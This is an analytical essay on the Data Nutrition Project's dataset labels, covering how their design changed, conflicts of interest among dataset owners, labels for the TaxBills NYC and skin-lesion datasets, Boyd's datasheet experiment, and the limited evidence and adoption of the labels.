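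Some of them also disclosed commercial interests. Peter Soyer owned shares in two companies and did regular teledermatology work for both. Soyer and Allan Halpern were also consultants to Canfield Scientific, whose image database two of the contributing centres used. There is no sign that these interests affected the data. But none of the second-generation Label's nine badges covers competing interests, and adding one would be an easy improvement. The funding badge might not reveal them, since a consultant's employer may not have paid for the dataset.

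JustFix has a different interest, since it exists to help tenants. It also maintains some of the data. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, links the later tax-bill counts to a JustFix code repository. In early 2023, JustFix gave such counts to THE CITY, hoping tenants would use them to investigate their buildings. THE CITY (2023) reported that landlords had registered 803,216 stabilized apartments for 2021, down from 869,220 in 2019. Over the same period, tax programmes had added about 10,000 apartments and about 4,900 had left the system legally, so roughly 71,000 were unaccounted for.

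A landlord group pointed to the natural lag in registrations, and the state housing agency said the pandemic had made it worse. JustFix's housing specialist called the data "distressing", given that a 2019 law had banned most deregulation. The state did receive many late registrations, but by December 2023 the agency said it had seen no abnormal delays that would explain the sustained drop. An alert could truthfully say "some landlords register late" or "some landlords hide apartments", but the two would give very different impressions.

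An owner's outlook can also affect the list of use cases. The six for TaxBills NYC are questions that tenants, journalists or regulators might ask. But a property investor could use the same counts to find buildings with few protected tenants, and the badge for a commercial licence suggests this would be allowed. Such a use can go unlisted without any dishonesty, because people who work on behalf of tenants think first of what tenants need.

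Chmielinski and colleagues had their own team help make every label, but they were still too optimistic in thinking that nobody could use the 2020 version to "ethics-wash" a dataset. The team could have found the duplicate skin images by comparing files and estimated skin tone from the pixels, but it could not have learned from the spreadsheet that the benign group included severely abnormal moles. For facts like that, which were the reason to consult the owners, the team depended on the owners' honesty. A second expert with no ties to the dataset, or with opposing interests, would be a better safeguard. For TaxBills NYC, a landlord group could have read the draft.

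### Data that outsiders cannot see

Chmielinski and colleagues chose open datasets because they were easier to work with. They acknowledge that their process requires a third party, the Data Nutrition Project, to access the data. Many companies can't or won't allow this, for privacy reasons or to protect trade secrets. The process therefore excludes many proprietary datasets, although buyers and regulators may need labels most for these, since they can't inspect the data themselves.

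Chmielinski and colleagues were considering software that would generate labels automatically. A company could run it on its own computers and publish only the label, so no outsider would have to see the data. The software could count missing values and find duplicates, but the company would still have to explain how it had collected the data and which uses it considered risky, and no outsider would check its answers.

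The project now offers to work with owners of proprietary datasets to build "certified" labels. This keeps outsiders involved, but only when an owner asks, and owners have less reason to ask the more they have to hide. If the owner pays for the label, the project also has a financial interest in keeping the owner happy.

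## Later labels and the evidence of their effect

The third-generation Label has a section for uses to avoid, which the 2020 design lacked. The Data Nutrition Project dates this version to 2022. According to Consumer Reports' *Data Nutrition Project*, the team planned to launch it in early 2023 with a test version of the Label Maker, a web form that lets other people write labels.

The new page has four panes, all visible at once. About the Label runs across the top, and the dataset's metadata is down the left side. The right side has the Use Case Matrix, which covers intended and high-risk uses, and the Inference Risks, where the label's maker rates possible problems with the data.

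| | Second-generation Label (2020) | Third-generation Label (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Badges | Short answers to standard questions | Kept |
| Layout | Three panes, opened one at a time | Four panes, visible together |
| Uses | Use cases, each with predictions to choose from | Intended and high-risk uses |
| Problems | Alerts for the reader's chosen use | Inference risks |
| Colour | Whether there is a known remedy | Level of concern |
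| Who writes it | At first, the project's team with dataset owners and experts | Anyone who fills in the Label Maker |

A list of high-risk uses makes "ethics-washing" a little harder, because an empty list is easier to notice than one troubling use missing from a list of use cases. TaxBills NYC also has a third-generation label, and a property investor's search for buildings with few protected tenants would be an obvious entry in its list of high-risk uses. But the label's maker still decides what to list, and in 2024 the project was still refining how it validates labels.

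The new layout also moves away from the idea behind the 2020 redesign, that practitioners should see only the problems relevant to their use. It always shows the risks, so practitioners whose use is not on the list see them too. The drawback is that readers have to do more themselves to work out which risks matter to them.

### A label for 400,000 skin images

The most complete account of a third-generation label describes the one for SLICE-3D, a collection of more than 400,000 images of skin lesions from seven dermatology centres. The images are crops from 3D total body photographs, which doctors use to track a patient's lesions over time. Each crop shows a square of skin 15 millimetres across, according to ISIC, which used the collection for its 2024 competition. More than 13,000 people entered and made over 79,000 submissions, so a fault in the data could have affected many models.

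To make the label described in *Improving dataset transparency in dermatologic Artificial Intelligence using a dataset nutrition label*, Li, Taylor and colleagues (2025) answered about 60 questions in the Label Maker on matters such as ownership, licensing, collection, ethical review, intended uses and risks. The exact number varies because some answers lead to further questions. They took their answers from the published description of the dataset, the metadata on the competition's website and correspondence with the curators. Two dermatologists who research AI reviewed the draft in remote working sessions. After several rounds of revision, the Data Nutrition Project approved the final version.

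They identified these limitations:

- There is no record of the patients' skin tone.
- Benign lesions greatly outnumber malignant ones.
- Some rare diagnoses, such as Merkel cell carcinoma, are absent.
- The crops have a lower resolution than photographs from a modern smartphone.
- The data may contain hidden proxies or under-represent some groups.

The label recommends using the data to train triage algorithms, which sort cases by urgency, on images taken without a dermatoscope. It advises against using the data to diagnose rare lesions or deploying the resulting models on people with darker skin.

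This advice is harder to follow than it looks, because a triage service that accepts photographs from the public will receive some from people with darker skin. The recommended use therefore includes one that the label advises against. Li and colleagues cite earlier research that found leading models did significantly worse on darker skin. A developer could turn those patients away, which would be unfair, or collect more images and test the model on them first. Someone who read only the list of recommended uses could miss the problem.

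"Triage" is also too broad a category to show whether the data is suitable. Suppose a model catches 90% of malignant lesions and wrongly flags 5% of benign ones. If one lesion in 1,000 is malignant, as might happen when a camera records every mole on the body, fewer than 2% of the flagged lesions are cancers. If patients send in only the lesions that worry them and one in 20 is malignant, almost half of the flagged lesions are cancers. The model's threshold would probably have to differ between the two services.

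### Green, yellow and gray

Li and colleagues coloured each risk green for "safe", yellow for "risky" or grey for "unknown". This is closer to what most people expect from a coloured warning than the 2020 scheme, in which the colours showed whether a risk had a known remedy.

The gray mark is the best addition. Readers of a 2020 label couldn't tell whether somebody had ruled out a problem or nobody had looked for it. A gray mark means that nobody knows whether the problem exists, which is often the case when there is little metadata.

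Li and colleagues call this a severity scale, but it has only one colour for all risks, so slight and severe risks look the same. The colours also no longer show whether a practitioner can do anything about a problem. This could badly mislead people who know the older labels, because yellow used to mean that a problem had a remedy and can now mark a problem without one.

### Choosing between two skin datasets

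The ISIC 2020 images also have a third-generation label, and Li and colleagues compare ISIC 2020 with SLICE-3D to show how a practitioner might choose between them. They suggest ISIC 2020, which consists of high-quality dermoscopic images, for tools for dermatologists who routinely use a dermatoscope. They suggest SLICE-3D for triage, where the images may be patients' phone photographs. The labels have the same structure, so a practitioner can compare them section by section.

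The advice is sensible, but this is an easy case because any description of the two datasets would tell a developer that one has dermoscopic images and the other has crops from body photographs. A better test would use two datasets of the same kind that differ in something less obvious, such as how doctors confirmed the diagnoses. Choosing between these two datasets also doesn't address skin tone, which neither records. The SLICE-3D crops are less sharp than real phone photographs, so a developer would still need to test the model on real ones.

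Comparisons like this depend on consistent labels. Li and colleagues acknowledge that labels may vary because making them involves some subjectivity. For example, one reviewer might mark a shortage of malignant lesions as risky while another marks a similar shortage in another dataset as safe. The project could check for this by asking two teams to label the same dataset separately, but Li and colleagues report no such check.

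### Do labels change what people do?

Li and colleagues did not test whether their label affected which data people chose or how well their models worked. They say this effect "remains underexplored" and call for research on how people use labels in practice. Consumer Reports noted before the 2023 launch that the project planned user research with data scientists, but no results seem to have appeared, and nobody else seems to have published a user study of the Label. There is also little research on whether documentation frameworks in general meet practitioners' needs, according to *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, the interview study of 14 practitioners at one company.

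The closest substitute is an experiment on datasheets, the longer documents that influenced the 2020 redesign. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, gave 23 machine-learning engineers a deliberately troubling task. A fictional jewellery chain wanted software to detect faces in its shops, and later to recognize repeat thieves and predict suspicious behaviour. All the engineers received the same 171 photographs of faces, which Boyd had chosen to show mostly men (71%) and people who appeared white (89%).

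Boyd also gave 11 randomly chosen members of the group of engineers a datasheet about the photographs. Everyone then thought aloud for about 25 minutes while working on a plan. In an interview afterwards, Boyd began with general questions about the plan and asked directly about ethical or legal issues only at the end.

| | With a datasheet (11) | Without (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Raised an ethical issue while working | 7 | 4 |
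| First raised one during the general questions | 1 | 3 |
| First raised one when asked about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never raised one | 1 | 0 |
| Considered replacing the dataset | 4 | 0 |

The result is encouraging but weak. If the datasheet had no effect, chance would produce a gap of seven to four or larger in its favour about 15% of the time. The last row is more relevant to the Label, which is supposed to help people choose data, and chance would produce that result only about 4% of the time. However, this was one of many comparisons Boyd could have made, and the engineers only talked about finding other data. Boyd also used recordings that showed who had a datasheet to judge what counted as raising an issue.

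A larger experiment would be fairly easy to run. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the proportions expected to notice an issue with and without the document. The constant 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level. With Boyd's proportions, 7/11 and 4/12, n is about 39. Boyd gave each engineer a $40 gift card, so paying two groups of 39 the same amount would cost $3,120. The Label might have a smaller effect, which would take more people to detect, but cost alone doesn't explain why nobody has run such a study.

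### What the datasheet experiment suggests about the Label

Some of Boyd's observations support using a shorter document. Three engineers opened the datasheet, remarked on its length and moved on to something else, although all three came back to it later. Another engineer dismissed much of the datasheet as irrelevant until they read the question about whether anyone had analysed the impact on the people in the photographs. The answer was no, and the engineer said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable". The Label's badges answer standard questions like this, including whether the data had an ethical review, so a "no" on a badge might have a similar effect.

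Other observations favour the longer document. The datasheet prompted engineers to think of an ethical issue six times, and three of those times they were reading about something technical, such as how the photographs were selected. A short label could easily omit such details. One engineer also took the datasheet's existence as a sign that somebody had probably discussed some of the concerns about the data. A neat label with badges and green marks might reassure people even more, whether or not the data is sound.

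Simply asking about ethics worked well. By the end of the interviews, 22 of the 23 engineers had raised at least one ethical issue, and the other engineer had never read the datasheet. If a label is meant to make people think about ethics, a colleague who asks the right question at a meeting may do nearly as much with much less work.

But asking practitioners questions doesn't give them facts they lack. The engineers could see that most of the faces belonged to white men, although one without a datasheet still thought the data was "almost uniformly distributed". A skin image doesn't show whether a doctor did a biopsy, and Boyd's experiment was not designed to measure how much it helps to tell practitioners such facts. A better test would give practitioners several datasets with hidden faults, provide labels to some of the practitioners, chosen at random, and compare the two groups' choices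 and the performance of their models.

### Awards, labels and adoption

The Data Nutrition Project has had more success in winning awards and grants than in producing evidence of its labels' effect. The 2020 design won an Ars Electronica award, and the project lists a 2023 grant from the Mozilla Foundation to explore AI auditing. The Burroughs Wellcome Fund also supported its work with Rotemberg on an independent audit framework for medical AI. These grants show that funders trust the team, but both were for auditing, not labels.

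It is unclear how many labels exist, but at least four datasets have one made with the third-generation design or the Label Maker: TaxBills NYC, ISIC 2020, SLICE-3D and LAION-5B. Google's Data Cards, another kind of structured dataset summary, also started small, with just over 20 in use according to *Data Cards* (2022). By comparison, Boyd noted in 2020 that one repository, OpenML, listed more than 2,600 open datasets.

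LAION-5B, by far the largest of the four, consists of billions of links to web images with accompanying text. Developers have used it to train large models that handle both images and language. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION (2024), the organisation behind the dataset, released a cleaned version the following August after checking the data against lists of known links and image fingerprints.

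A label's maker could hardly have found those links by filling in a questionnaire, since nobody can know the contents of billions of web pages from memory. A label for a dataset this large needs results from people or software that have searched the data. The cleaned LAION data comes in two versions, and a label for the original doesn't automatically apply to either.

The effort needed to make labels is an obstacle to wider use. Li and colleagues say that manual work and expert review take resources that may not be available, and that a label's maker may be unable to get the necessary metadata. *Data Tools*, a Data x Direction blog post about the Label Maker, also cites the manual effort and the difficulty of changing an organisation's habits. It suggests that labels suit structured data better than text or images, but three of the four datasets above consist mainly of images.

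Most dataset owners also don't have to document their datasets thoroughly. *TEDI* (2025) observes that no global standard requires dataset documentation to contain specific information. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* points out that many popular datasets date from a time when people paid less attention to documentation, and their owners have often not updated it. The Label Maker lets outsiders write labels for these datasets, but they may struggle to find anyone who remembers how the data was created.

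In November 2025, Li and colleagues wrote that work was under way to automate parts of the process and to add quantitative summaries, such as charts of how the data is distributed. The Label's makers had set such summaries aside in 2020, expecting to bring them back later. Their paper is the latest clear sign of progress on the Label, and it is uncertain how active the project has been in 2026.
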